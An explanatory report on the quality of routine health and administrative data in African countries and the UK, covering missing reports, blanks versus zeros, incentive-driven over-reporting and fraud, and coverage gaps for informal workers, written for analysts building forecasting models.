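A report counts as received even if most of its lines are empty. *Quality of routine health data in DHIS2 in South Africa* (Thabethe and Mathews, 2024) examined 265 public facilities in the Eastern Cape from April 2017 to March 2020. The facilities sent 99.5% of their monthly reports, but those reports contained only 49.7% of the values expected for 77 data items. The 99.5% figure is somewhat inflated because the study excluded facilities that were "intermittent" during the period. The overall completeness score of 74.6% is the average of these two percentages and is far from both.

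DHIS2's built-in report on missing data omitted about two-thirds of these gaps. It listed 121,199 missing values, but another 248,153 expected values were neither in the data nor on the list. It is safer to build the full table of expected values first and then check which ones exist. Analysts should also calculate completeness separately for the label and each feature, since a high average can hide a nearly empty column.

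Timeliness is the share of expected reports that arrive by the deadline. It matters because a forecast can use only the reports that have arrived when it runs. Late reporting is usually invisible in data downloaded long after the months they cover, because the late reports have had time to arrive. Muhoza and colleagues, for example, downloaded their data in October 2019, almost two years after the last month they studied. Huda and colleagues could not measure timeliness because they had not collected the data month by month. A developer who saves a dated copy of the database every month can later train and test the model on the data that were available at the time.

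### Blank or zero

*A roadmap for using DHIS2 data to track progress* (Farnham, Loss and colleagues, 2023), which uses data from four African countries, describes the difficulty of telling zeros from missing values as a key frustration for analysts. Switching on zero storage solves only part of the problem, because staff must also enter the zeros. In Senegal, the rules require a zero, but nurses sometimes leave the field empty.

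Githinji and colleagues studied the reporting of 19 malaria items by 6,235 public and 3,143 private facilities in Kenya between 2011 and 2015. Kenyan facilities do not usually enter zeros, so the researchers treated every blank as missing. By this measure, public facilities reported 26.5% of the expected values for confirmed malaria in young children in 2011 and 41.9% in 2015. Private facilities reached only 23.1%. Around Lake Victoria, where malaria is common, the figure for public facilities was 84% in 2015. In areas with little malaria, most facilities reported no confirmed cases, and the researchers think it likely that most of them had none in at least some months. The national figure therefore reflects both poor reporting and an absence of disease.

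A drug shortage can also look like a failure to report. Clinics in Kenya's high-malaria counties give pregnant women sulfadoxine–pyrimethamine to prevent malaria. Completeness for the first dose fell from 72.9% in 2014 to 53.7% in 2015, while completeness for new antenatal clients kept rising nationwide. Clinics would be unlikely to keep counting pregnant women but stop counting doses, and Kenya ran out of the medicine in 2015, so many of the blanks probably meant that the clinic had given no doses. Comparing related items on the same form can often show what a blank means.

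Without such a clue, an analyst must decide whether to treat blanks as missing or as zeros, and either choice can introduce errors. Suppose a clinic has no malaria in nine months of the year, leaves the malaria line blank in those months, and reports four cases in each of the other three. Treating blanks as missing gives an average of four cases a month when the true average is one, so a model trained on this data will predict too much malaria in places with few cases. Treating blanks as zeros gives the right average for this clinic, but it wrongly records a month without malaria when a busy clinic forgets to fill in the line.

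Treating blanks as zeros also erases the evidence that data are missing. Bangladesh has two public health directorates with separate databases. In the directorate that uses DHIS2, facilities sent 98% of their reports, but 35% of the values were missing. The other directorate's database had no missing values, because its software stores a zero for every blank. Huda and colleagues could not tell how many of those zeros were real.

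A more careful rule uses a related item to decide whether a blank means zero. *Quality of routine health data at the onset of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ayele, Gage and colleagues, 2023) treated a blank for maternal deaths as zero if the facility had reported deliveries that month, and as missing otherwise. This is sensible for rare events in small facilities, but it would still give a false zero to a hospital that reported its deliveries but not its maternal deaths.

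Filling blanks with estimates has the opposite risk, because it can turn a blank that really meant zero into cases that never happened. Muhoza and colleagues took this approach, replacing missing counts with predictions from a statistical model. It is worth training the forecasting model under more than one rule for handling blanks. If a district's forecast changes much between rules, someone should find out what the blanks there mean before anyone relies on the forecast. For future data, Githinji and colleagues suggest that DHIS2 should require a number, even if it is zero, for key malaria items and mark untouched fields as "no data reported".

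### When reporting falls, services seem to fall

Suppose 100 clinics each see 50 patients a month, and ten of them stop reporting. The recorded total drops from 5,000 to 4,500, although the clinics still treat as many people. Dividing 4,500 by the 90% reporting rate gives the correct total, but only because the clinics that stopped reporting are as busy as the others.

This became a practical concern in 2020, when governments used routine data to see whether COVID-19 had disrupted other health care. Ayele and colleagues checked the completeness of 40 items in Ethiopia, Haiti, Laos, Nepal and one South African province, before the pandemic and during its first nine months. They found little sign of the problem. Completeness was above 95% for most items and rose by two percentage points on average. The largest falls were for single services, such as cervical cancer screening in Haiti (17 points)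 and visits for acute malnutrition in Nepal (14 points), so whole facilities probably did not stop reporting. Some may have stopped offering the service.

The method could still have missed some unreported data. The researchers took the number of expected reports from the month with the most reports, which would be too low if any facility failed to report that month. The data from Nepal and from Ethiopia's smaller facilities were also district or municipal totals, so a clinic's missing report would not show up as missing data if other clinics in the same area reported.

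*Health service utilisation during the COVID-19 pandemic in sub-Saharan Africa in 2020* (Amouzou, Maïga and colleagues, 2022) found stable reporting in most of its 12 countries, but completeness in Nigeria fell from 79% in 2019 to 68% in 2020. If the facilities that didn't report were like the rest, that drop alone would have cut recorded services by about 14%. The study left out some data because national strikes had disrupted reporting in Burkina Faso, Kenya and Liberia. That makes sense for measuring a trend, but someone building a forecast should keep the strike months, because there will be more strikes.

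*Use of routine health information systems to monitor disruptions of coverage*, a review of research on services during the pandemic, found that only 12 of the studies it covered (5%) tried to measure whether the quality of the data had changed. Five of those 12 found that it had.

The same question arose again in January 2025, when the United States froze its foreign aid. In April, DHIS2's *Now is the time to invest in locally-owned health data systems* (2025) stated that all national systems built on the software were still online, although data collection for some programmes, such as tuberculosis, had stopped where US projects paid the staff. These findings came from an informal survey of the groups that support the software. They included no reporting rates, so they could not show whether fewer clinics were sending data to the systems that were still online.

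Evidence from clinics suggests that record-keeping suffered after the US cut foreign aid. *The perceived impacts of United States foreign development assistance reductions* (Tantum, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 facilities in Zambia in April and May 2025. Staff at 24 of them described changes due to the cuts, and individual health workers mentioned layoffs and more difficulty using electronic records. The researchers hand-picked the facilities, so the proportion may not hold for the whole country. *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* (Brazier, Duda and colleagues, 2026) also found continuing disruption to record-keeping in mid-2025 among HIV clinics in 32 countries.

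The most detailed figures come from PEPFAR, the US programme against HIV, which collects data separately from national systems. Its recorded number of people on treatment fell from 19.0 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 15.5 million in the first quarter of 2025. Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze*, sorted 31,628 sites by their reporting history to separate real changes from missing reports. At the 71.5% of sites that reported in all eight quarters from October 2023 to September 2025, the number of patients fell by only about 0.35 million. Sites with gaps in their reporting accounted for 3.1 million of the 3.5 million fall. By the third quarter of 2025, the total had risen to 20.1 million, 1% below a year earlier.

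Most of the apparent collapse therefore came from missing reports. South Africa has almost 60% of the sites with gaps, partly because some of its results arrive only once a year. Sorting sites this way cannot show what happened at those that stopped reporting for good, which had 441,822 patients on treatment before then. The sites that kept reporting are also a favourable sample, because clinics that still have staff to fill in forms probably still have staff to treat patients.

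The same method can show how much of a district's fall comes from sites that stopped reporting. In the *Malawi PEPFAR 2025 Data Release* from amfAR, a US AIDS research foundation, the recorded number of people on treatment fell by 5,101 in Mangochi and by 18,544 in Blantyre. Sites that had stopped reporting accounted for 4,909 of the fall in Mangochi but only 1,779 in Blantyre. Blantyre probably lost patients at clinics that were still reporting, but it is unclear whether many people in Mangochi lost treatment.

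### Comparing silent and reporting facilities

Once the table is sound, the analyst can calculate the share of expected reports that are missing, broken down by region, size, ownership, season, medicine stock and past caseload. Farnham and colleagues also suggest using software to group facilities with similar reporting patterns, which can identify facilities that report reliably but would be hidden in a regional average.

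The share of cases missing from the data can differ from the share of reports missing. Muhoza and colleagues fitted a smooth seasonal curve to the reported malaria cases and used it to estimate the missing months at each facility. In 2014 about 15% of values were missing, but those months held an estimated 23.5% of the cases, so the average missing month had more than one and a half times as many cases as the average reported month. By 2017 the estimated share of cases missing had fallen to 5.3%. The method assumes that case counts in the missing months were normal for the facility and season, so if clinics failed to report during unusually bad months, the true share of cases missing was larger.

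In Senegal, reporting was generally weakest in the areas with the most malaria, which are largely rural, and the researchers suspect that poor electricity and telephone connections are the cause. If that is the whole explanation, the gaps would be MAR once data on electricity and phone coverage are included. Hospitals reported less reliably than smaller public facilities, possibly because health districts don't supervise them directly. In Kenya, Githinji and colleagues attribute poor private reporting to a lack of incentives and enforcement. Whether a private clinic reports may then have little to do with its malaria cases, but its patients can still differ from those at public clinics.

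Comparing seasons is a rough test of whether overworked staff stop reporting when malaria is high. If they do, more reports should be missing in the rainy season. In Senegal, the share of expected cases that districts reported was 7.5% higher in the rainy season than in the dry season. The share of facilities that sent a report was only 1.3% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Part of the seasonal gap may come from facilities leaving entries blank when they had no cases, because months without malaria are more common in the dry season. The result is evidence against overload as the main cause of missing reports in Senegal, but a national average would not reveal a few clinics that stopped reporting during severe outbreaks.

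### Testing whether silence follows unusual months

A closer test compares each facility with its own past. For each month a facility reported, the analyst divides its case count by its usual count for that time of year, then checks whether it reported the following month. If 5% of facilities fail to report after a normal month and 15% fail to report after a month with twice the usual cases, facilities are more likely to miss a report after a surge.

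Some facilities report badly all the time, and some months are bad for everyone. A regression can allow for both:

log-odds of silence for facility i in month t = aᵢ + sₜ + b × log(uᵢ,ₜ₋₁).

Here aᵢ is the facility's general tendency not to report, sₜ is the effect of the month across all facilities, and u is the previous month's count divided by the usual count, with 1 added to both to handle zeros. A positive b means a facility is more likely to stop reporting after a month with more cases than usual. The test covers only the first missing month in each gap, because later months have no report just before them.

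A facility's past counts are also a fair baseline only if the practices that produce them stay the same. In Senegal, clinics did more than twice as many malaria tests in 2017 as the average for the previous three years, largely because a policy introduced in 2015 required them to test every young child with a fever. Almost every clinic would have looked unusual compared with its own past.

Same-month counts from neighbouring clinics can be a better proxy for a missing count than last month's count, and so can the facility's first report after the gap. If facilities fail to report more often when their neighbours have many cases, the analyst has good reason to suspect that the gaps are MNAR and should add the neighbours' counts to the model. None of these tests can prove MNAR, because they all use recorded numbers, and MNAR means that the chance of a gap still depends on the missing count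 after accounting for those numbers.

Clinic A in the invented district reported 31 cases in April and filed no report for May. If May was an ordinary month and staff were still working through April's forms, the missing report depends on April's recorded count, and the May count is missing at random (MAR) once the model includes April's. If May brought 90 cases and nobody had time to add them up, the May count is missing not at random (MNAR). The table would look the same either way, so the analyst would have to send someone to read the clinic's register for May.

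## Finding where payment and targets distort the records

Clinic A in the invented district had nothing to gain by hiding its May count, but many facilities and offices gain or lose by what they record, because a payment, a target or an inspection depends on the number. An analyst can work out most of these motives before opening the data and predict which numbers are likely to be too high, too low or missing.

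### Who gains if a number is high, low or absent

For each item the model will use, the analyst asks what would happen to the people who record it if the number were one higher, one lower or missing. Sometimes the answer is in a contract. In 2012 Benin began paying some health centres a fixed price for each service, which is called performance-based financing. *Exploring implementation practices in results-based financing* (Antony, Bertone and Barthes, 2017) lists the 2014 prices, including $15.30 for a normal delivery and $0.71 for an ordinary consultation. Staff could take up to half of this money as bonuses. An analyst would therefore expect both counts to be too high, and would worry more about deliveries.

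The last column of this table gives the error to expect in some common cases, before anyone looks at the data.

| Item | Who gains if it is high | Who gains if it is low | Who gains if it is absent | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries, with a payment for each | The clinic and its staff | Nobody | Nobody | Too high |
| Vaccination coverage, with a target | The district and the ministry | Nobody | A district far below its target | Too high, with the worst districts missing |
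| Maternal deaths, where managers look for someone to blame | Nobody | The staff on duty | The staff on duty | Too low, or blank |
| Hospital admissions on insurance claims | The hospital | The insurer | Nobody | Too high |
| Positive malaria tests, where auditors compare them with medicine used | A clinic that cannot account for its medicine | Nobody | The same clinic | Too high, or blank |
| Expired drugs, where an inspector may close the facility | Nobody | The facility | The facility | Too low, or blank |
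| Patients who miss a treatment target | Nobody | The practice | The practice, if the rules let it exclude them | Too low |

The "absent" column is easy to forget. British general practices earn money for meeting treatment targets, but they are allowed to leave certain patients out of the calculation, for example when a drug doesn't suit them. *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that practices can abuse this rule. The patients they exclude are slightly more likely to be old, poor and ill with several diseases, and more likely to die in the following year. A model trained only on the remaining patients would make the population look healthier than it is.

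A motive matters less if cheating is likely to cost more than it earns. Let b be the payment for one invented case, q the chance that a checker catches it, and L the loss if that happens. Inventing the case pays when

b > q × L.

With a 5% chance of detection, reporting a false delivery in Benin would be profitable unless the loss from being caught exceeded $306. Antony and colleagues found that officials there usually preferred to have a conversation rather than impose a fine, so that loss was often close to zero.

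Price alone is a poor guide to the size of the error. Between 2012 and 2015, the gap between what Benin's facilities claimed and what checkers accepted averaged 4% for new family planning users, for whom clinics were paid $3.57 or $12.85 each, depending on the method. The gap averaged 51% for hospital referrals, which paid about $2 each. A referral counted only if the patient arrived, which a clinic can't easily know, so many rejected referrals may have been honest mistakes. The analyst should therefore note both what each item pays and how hard it is to record correctly.

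Writing the predictions down first also protects against chance findings. An analyst who runs five tests on each of 40 items runs 200 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about ten will look suspicious even if nobody has cheated. The analyst can easily invent a motive for each of them afterwards.

### Payment for each vaccinated child

In 2000 Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poorer countries, began paying governments $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP3). Gavi used the governments' own reports to count these children. If the payments distorted the reports, reported coverage should become too high for this vaccine, in the countries that joined, after payments began.

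Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, used household surveys to estimate DTP3 coverage in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006, and subtracted their estimates from official coverage. The difference grew when Gavi's payments began, even after they allowed for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected every country at once. The 51 countries in the scheme reported vaccinating 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys implied 7.4 million, with an uncertainty range of 5.7 to 9.2 million. At $20 a child, the survey figure would have justified payments of about $150 million, but Gavi had paid $290 million.

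According to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), official coverage worldwide rose from 81% to 90% after Gavi's launch in 1999, while survey coverage rose from 69% to 74%. The gap between the two sources therefore grew from 12 to 16 percentage points. The evidence that payments distorted the records is this growth, because the 12-point gap existed before the payments began.

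Gavi replied that surveys tend to give lower figures, perhaps because they depend on mothers remembering each vaccination, and that the study had found no misuse of funds. It still suspended further payments while experts reviewed the scheme. Faulty memory explains why the two sources differ, but not why the gap widened when payments began, unless memories also got worse then. A commentary from the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, made the stronger objection that the surveys differed from one another in many ways, and that Lim and colleagues had examined only one possible explanation for the gap, the presence of Gavi's scheme.

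Comparing DTP3 with a second vaccine helps answer that objection. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2014) compares official and survey figures across Africa. The institute's report on their work, *Delivering on the Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2014), shows that over-reporting of DTP3 rose after the payments began, while over-reporting of measles vaccination, which earned no payment, stayed constant. The same health systems report both vaccines, and surveys ask the same mothers about both, so a general decline in record-keeping or memory would probably have affected both. *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, by the same two researchers, puts the resulting overestimate of DTP3 coverage at 5% across 41 African countries.

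Gavi's scheme was defunct by 2014, according to *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (Fan and McQueston, 2014), but official figures did not become more accurate. The World Health Organization and UNICEF adjust the coverage that governments report when other evidence contradicts it. In 1999 they changed the average figure from low-income countries by less than one percentage point, and in 2017 they cut it by six, according to the Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism*. The reason for the larger cut is unclear, and the two agencies may have become stricter. Either way, an analyst can't assume that a figure is accurate just because no payment depends on it.

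### Grants for each enrolled pupil

We would expect a similar distortion in school enrolment records. When many African governments abolished primary school fees, they began giving schools a grant for each pupil instead, so head teachers gained by reporting more pupils. Sandefur and Glassman used 46 surveys from 21 African countries to compare official enrolment rates with what households reported. Before a country abolished fees, the official rate was on average 2.4 percentage points above the survey rate. Afterwards, the gap grew by roughly ten points.

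Some of that growth may not come from false records. A register counts children who signed up, while a survey may ask who has attended recently. Free schooling could lead some children to sign up but rarely come, or to sign up at two schools. An unannounced headcount in class, followed by checking the absent names with their families, would distinguish these children from invented ones.

A private school that never registered with the government gets no grant, so it has little reason to report its enrolment. Official enrolment can be too high for public schools and too low for private ones, even when the national total looks about right. A model that uses these figures to assign teachers would send too many to some places and too few to others.

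Sandefur and Glassman describe governments misreporting vaccination to donors, and schools misreporting enrolment to their own governments. A model trained on the original facility reports doesn't inherit the error if a ministry inflates only the national total, but inflation by schools or clinics affects everything built on their reports. The analyst should therefore ask who gains from misreporting at each step between the register and the database.

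### How accurate are records that earn money?

Programmes that pay for results usually check the claims, which gives some direct evidence of how often the claims are wrong. *Using supervised learning to select audit targets in performance-based financing in health* (Grover, Bauhoff and Friedman, 2019) compared reports from 140 Zambian clinics with the clinics' own tally sheets and registers for 2013. It counted a clinic as over-reporting if its reports would have earned at least 10% more than its records justified. Between 15% and 23% of clinics over-reported in each quarter. Of those that did so in the first quarter, 58% did so again in the second. These rates include 35 clinics outside the payment scheme, so they don't show how much of the over-reporting the payments caused.

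If staff invent a patient in both the report and the register, comparing the two will not reveal it. In Zimbabwe, a programme paid staff for each medical circumcision, which lowers a man's risk of catching HIV. *A results to action framework for community verification* (Gorman, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) found that 94% of 36,877 reported circumcisions had a sufficiently complete record. Checkers then tried to find 3,676 of the patients and interviewed only 55%. Of those interviewed, 17% gave answers that did not match the record. Sites with better paperwork did no better when checkers spoke to patients (the correlation was −0.03).

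Staff may not have invented all the patients nobody could find. Nearly half of the checkers had met patients who admitted giving false details, some from embarrassment and some because they were boys whose parents had refused consent. But village leaders and neighbours had never heard of 35% of the patients, compared with the 15% or so that the checkers would have expected.

The programme paid more for patients aged 15 to 29, so comparing age groups gives a sharper test of whether payment distorted the records. In a related analysis, *Factors associated with overreporting based on community verification results* (Gorman, Arce and colleagues, 2025), the odds that an interview contradicted the record were 2.2 times as high for this group as for younger boys. However, parents answered for the youngest patients and may have remembered the operation better or been less embarrassed by it. Men aged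 30 and over are a fairer comparison because they answered for themselves and earned staff no extra money. Their odds were close to those of the boys, which fits the payment explanation, but they made up only 4% of the patients, so the estimate is very uncertain. The researchers had not predicted the age difference, and they found less over-reporting at distant sites, where they had expected more.

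Checking can improve the records. In the same analysis, the odds of a contradiction were 61% lower in a district's second round of checks than in its first. Staff may have kept better records, or stopped inventing patients, once they knew that someone would check. *Is Performance-Based Financing A Pathway to Strategic Purchasing in Sub-Saharan Africa?* reports that checks in Benin exposed faults in the national health information system, which the programme addressed over three years. In the clinics' invoices, however, Antony and colleagues found that the gaps between claimed and accepted services in Benin stayed much the same from 2012 to 2015.

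Results from Côte d'Ivoire were also mixed. *Counter-verification in performance-based financing* (Kiendrébéogo, Bediakon and colleagues, 2025) examined 14 rounds in which an outside firm rechecked figures that other checkers had already approved. The programme tolerated differences of up to 10%. At referral hospitals, the difference in the volume of services was 32% in the first round and 13% in the last, but it rose and fell in between with no clear trend. Most of the errors came from poor record-keeping and from services that did not meet the definition for payment.

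Checks can also be expensive. Benin spent about 50 cents on them for every dollar it paid to facilities. *Direct financial assistance for improved maternal and child health data* describes a pilot in Malawi that gave small, regular sums to the offices that manage health data instead of paying for the volume of services, so nobody earned more by reporting more patients. Data quality in Mwanza district improved over ten months.

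### False insurance claims in Kenya

Providers have a stronger motive to distort insurance claims than most monthly reports, because each claim is a request for money. Kenya's health ministry audited claims made to the country's public health insurer, the Social Health Authority, between October 2024 and April 2025. allAfrica's *Audit - Fake Claims Cost Sha Sh11bn in Losses* (2026) reports that the ministry found false claims, mostly from private hospitals, had cost 11 billion shillings. Some hospitals billed outpatient visits as admissions, some charged for services they never provided, and some reported an implausible number of caesarean sections.

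Each kind of fraud would distort a model trained on such claims in a different way. Suppose 1,000 people come to a hospital with a mild fever and 50 need a bed, but the hospital also bills 150 of the others as admissions. The model would learn that 20% of such patients need a bed, when the true figure is 5%, and a ministry that used its predictions to plan wards would build four times as many beds as these patients need. Claims for patients who don't exist would make the model forecast demand where there is none. If many hospitals overreport caesareans, the model would treat the inflated rate as normal, and an honest hospital might look as if it were neglecting women in labour. Because most false claims came from private hospitals, the model would also learn that private patients are sicker and costlier than they are. Testing the model on held-out claims would not reveal these errors, because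 those claims contain the same fraud.

A developer cannot work out the size of these errors from the audit's total in shillings, because it depends on what share of claims was false for each illness and hospital. The developer also cannot simply train a fraud model on the resulting investigations. The health minister sent 1,188 case files to investigators in September 2025, but 998 concerned facilities that were unregistered, unlicensed or below medical standards. Only 24 facilities had conclusive evidence of fraud against them. Whether the others committed fraud is unknown, and labeling them all honest would create the false zeros described earlier.

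### Signs of gaming and their innocent explanations

Without an audit, the analyst has to look for signs of gaming, which means changing the records or the work itself to earn a payment without serving its purpose. Every such sign has at least one innocent explanation.

To check for a jump when payment starts, the analyst fits a trend to the months before payment and measures how far later months depart from it. But a successful scheme would also produce a jump, and so could staff starting to record work they had always done. If a district has 1,000 deliveries a month and clinics go from recording 60% of them to 95%, the count rises from 600 to 950 with no extra births. The new figure is more accurate, but a model trained on data from before and after the change would fit the rise as growth in deliveries.

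The fullest evidence comes from the UK, which both started and stopped paying general practices for many measures of care. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies. One year after payment began, recorded quality was typically 6.1 percentage points above its earlier trend, but after three years it was only 0.7 points above. One year after payment stopped, it was 10.7 points below the trend from before the withdrawal. Some of that fall may reflect care that doctors still gave but no longer recorded, because the scheme counted unrecorded care as not given.

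To tell whether care improved or was only recorded more fully, the analyst needs an outcome that the paid staff don't record. In the UK, hospital admissions for related conditions fell 2.7% relative to other admissions in the first year of the payment scheme, which suggests that some of the improvement was real, although other policies changed too. *Improving health service delivery in conflict-affected settings* found that the reported volume of nine out of ten paid services rose in the first year of a scheme in Afghanistan, but the figures came from the facilities' own reports, so some of the rise may reflect changes in recording.

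**Paid items rise while unpaid ones do not.** Subtracting the change in an unpaid item from the change in a paid one at the same facility removes anything that affects both, such as a new clerk or a busier month. The comparison of DTP3 with measles does this in effect. A gap can appear without any distortion of the records if staff moved their effort to the paid work. This may have happened with the British measures that never earned money, where recorded quality was 1.9 points below trend after three years. If staff did more of the paid work, they should also have used more of the supplies it requires, and patients should remember it. A facility that reports 30% more vaccinations from the same number of doses has probably changed only its records.

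**Bunching just above a target.** Coverage rates normally spread smoothly, so about as many clinics should fall just below a target as just above it. If 50 clinics are within one percentage point of an 80% target, the probability of 40 or more being above it by chance is about 1 in 84,000. The same test works on individual patients. Ho and colleagues cite a study of British blood pressure readings, which found that readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than those at other times of year, and were at the target.

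Bunching can also come from honest effort. A clinic at 79% has good reason to call in a few more patients before the deadline, and a doctor who sees a high reading may be right to measure again. The analyst can check whether the patients' next readings, after the deadline, stay low. A change in the target also helps to rule out rounding, because a cluster caused by the target will move with it, while one caused by staff preferring round numbers will stay where it was.

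**Repeated or rounded values.** When monthly counts vary over a wide range, each final digit should appear about 10% of the time. Too many zeros and fives suggest that someone estimated the counts, and the same total month after month suggests that someone copied it. But small clinics can repeat small numbers by chance, and a ward that is always full will correctly report similar totals. The next step is to check the paper records. Checkers in Zimbabwe found details copied from one patient's record to another, the same signature on several patients' forms, and addresses in an area of demolished houses. In Côte d'Ivoire, checkers found several inks on a single invoice. Such signs are not conclusive, since an overworked nurse may complete a day's forms in one sitting with whatever pen is at hand. A clinic's appointment book or its use of surgical kits can show whether the patients came.

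**Impossible volumes.** Some records show more activity than people or machines could carry out. Kenya's health minister told senators that the insurer's AI fraud detector had flagged a parent with 381 registered dependants and patients recorded as having dialysis ten times a day, according to allAfrica. The dependants might come from a default identity number. The dialysis claims might be several weeks of treatment that a clerk entered under one date. Comparing the treatment and claim dates with each other and with the dialysis machine's log would show whether this happened. Coverage above 100% often results from an old population estimate or from counting patients from the next district. This test won't catch a fraudster who keeps claims within the possible range.

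### When a model rewards the gaming

Suppose two clinics each attend 500 deliveries a year, and a ministry divides $100,000 between them in proportion to predicted deliveries. One clinic reports 600. A model trained on the reports predicts 600 and 500, so the exaggerating clinic gets $54,545 and the honest one $45,455. The honest clinic has lost $4,545 and can recover it only by exaggerating too, which would make next year's training data worse.

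Ordinary testing would again favour the model that learned the error. If the ministry also used predictions to judge performance, the honest clinic would look less productive than a neighbouring clinic that did the same work.

Using a model can also give staff a motive to distort records that they didn't have when they made the training data. A clinic may count fever cases honestly for years because nothing depends on the count. Once a model uses that count to distribute medicine or money, the clinic gains by reporting more cases. Tests on the old data can't detect this because the gaming hasn't started yet. The analyst therefore has to fill in the incentive table twice, once for the rules that applied when staff made the records and once for the rules that will apply when the model is in use. In the UK, recorded quality changed within a year of payments starting, so the old records may become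 a poor guide just as quickly.

A model can help detect gaming if its labels come from checked records. Grover and colleagues trained several models on the Zambian data to predict which clinics over-report, so that auditors could visit those first. The best model found over-reporting more reliably than random visits did. But the models' inputs included verified counts as well as reported ones, and a clinic that nobody has visited has no verified count. A ministry using such a model to choose where to send its auditors would therefore probably get lower accuracy than the study measured.

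## Checking who never enters the records, with informal workers as the main case

An auditor can check a clinic's figures because the clinic is on the ministry's list, but a street trader who has never joined an insurer or appeared on a payroll has no entry to check. An agency can find such a coverage gap only by comparing its records with an outside source, such as a census, another organisation's list, or a labour-force survey, in which a sample of households report who works and in what kind of job.

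### Comparing a register with the population

A group's coverage is the number of its members in the records divided by the number in the population. For example, a health insurer in an invented city compares its register with a labour-force survey.

| Group | Workers, according to the survey | On the register | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried workers | 17,000 | 16,500 | 97% |
| Traders and craftspeople | 33,000 | 19,800 | 60% |
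| Casual labourers | 50,000 | 15,000 | 30% |
| All workers | 100,000 | 51,300 | 51% |

Labourers make up half of the city's workers but only 29% of the register, so a model trained on it would learn mostly from other people. The comparison needs groups that both sources record. If the register doesn't record occupation, the insurer can calculate the 51% but not the figures above it.

Comparing totals can make coverage look too high, because registers also contain duplicates and people who have died or moved away. A register that leaves out 100 people and lists another 100 twice appears to have 100% coverage. The insurer can avoid this error by looking up each surveyed person in the register.

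The population figure can be wrong too. In September 2026 Kenya's health minister said that the Social Health Authority, the country's public health insurer, had signed up 32.6 million people, or 68% of the population. That percentage implies a population of about 48 million, close to the 2019 census count. Mwanaspoti's *Only 3.1m Kenyans have taken means test for subsidised SHIF scheme* puts the population at over 50 million, which would make coverage 65% at most. Coverage also varies by area. Kahenda's *SHA enrollment hits 32.2 million but only 5 million pay premiums* reports that Mombasa had the highest registration rate, at 80%.

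The answer depends even more on what counts as being in the records. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), a guide by the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, gives the Authority's figures for the end of March 2026. The Authority had registered 30.13 million people, 16.81 million of them principal members and the rest dependants, but only 4.78 million members were actively contributing. About 4.2 million principal members had formal jobs, where employers deduct the contribution from their pay. If all of them were up to date, only about 0.6 million of the 12.6 million informal members (5%) were also up to date. A model trained on hospital claims would therefore learn little about informal workers, even though they are most of the principal members, and some of the claims it learned from would be false.

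Kenya's previous insurer had a similar gap between membership and cover. It listed about 30 million members and dependants in June 2022, but allAfrica's *Kenya's President Rushed Through Universal Health Reforms* (2026) cites official figures showing that only about a quarter of Kenyans had any health cover by 2023, most of them formal workers. That is 12 or 13 million people, less than half the number the insurer had listed. Lapsed memberships probably explain much of the difference.

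People can also be missing from households that are on the list. In 2020 Kenya began paying for health insurance for poor families. According to KEMRI-Wellcome Trust's *Identifying the Poor for Health Insurance Subsidies* (2024), the programme enrolled 882,291 households, but only 48% completed biometric registration. Counties were rushing to fill their quotas and at first had to give details only for the head of each household, so many spouses and children were never listed. Counting households would not reveal this gap. Some counties chose families with a questionnaire and others relied on local leaders, and *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem* (2026) traces this variation partly to gaps in national data. Equally poor families in different counties therefore did not have the same chance of being recorded.

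### Estimating how many people are on neither list

Without a good census or survey, an analyst can sometimes use two incomplete lists to estimate how many people are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose 600 of a town's informal workers are on the insurer's register, 300 belong to a savings group, and 180 are on both lists. The register therefore includes 60% of the savings group. If members of the group are as likely to register as everyone else, the register also includes 60% of all informal workers, so the town has 600/0.6 = 1,000 of them. In general,

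estimated population = people on list A × people on list B / people on both.

The two lists contain 720 different people, so an estimated 280 are on neither.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, so being on one doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. This assumption often fails for informal workers. A trader with a fixed stall and an identity card can join both the insurer and the savings group more easily than a labourer who moves from site to site. The next table shows a town where this happens.

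| | Traders | Labourers | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| On the register | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| In the savings group | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| On both lists | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| Estimate from the formula | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The totals for the whole town are the same as before, so the formula again gives 1,000, but the town has 1,500 informal workers. Applying the formula to traders and labourers separately gives the right answer, because within each group the lists are independent. An analyst who didn't know people's occupations could not tell from the two lists whether the town had 1,000 informal workers or 1,500.

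Other problems make the estimate too high. If the second list contained patients who paid their hospital bills in cash, insured people would rarely be on it, and the small overlap would make the population look larger than it is. Poor matching has the same effect. If clerks missed 30 of the 180 matches because of misspelled names, the estimate would rise to 1,200.

If both organisations require an identity card, people without one cannot be on either list, and the estimate leaves them out. A random household survey makes a better second list, because nobody's chance of selection depends on whether they registered. But a survey that selects people by their address misses people without an address.

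### Estimating income without payslips

Better coverage does not help if the register lacks the information the agency needs. The Elephant, a Kenyan publication, reports that 83% of Kenya's workers are informal and have no reliable income records. Kenyan law still requires households to pay the Social Health Authority 2.75% of their income, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about $2.30) a month. A model trained on payroll returns would learn only from the other 17% of workers.

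The Authority estimates informal households' income with a proxy means test. Families answer questions about things such as their roof, toilet, radio and schooling, and a formula converts the answers into an estimated income. The formula was trained on a 2021 government survey of about 17,000 households, which measured consumption, the value of the goods and services a household uses. Surveys often measure consumption because people report their spending more accurately than their earnings.

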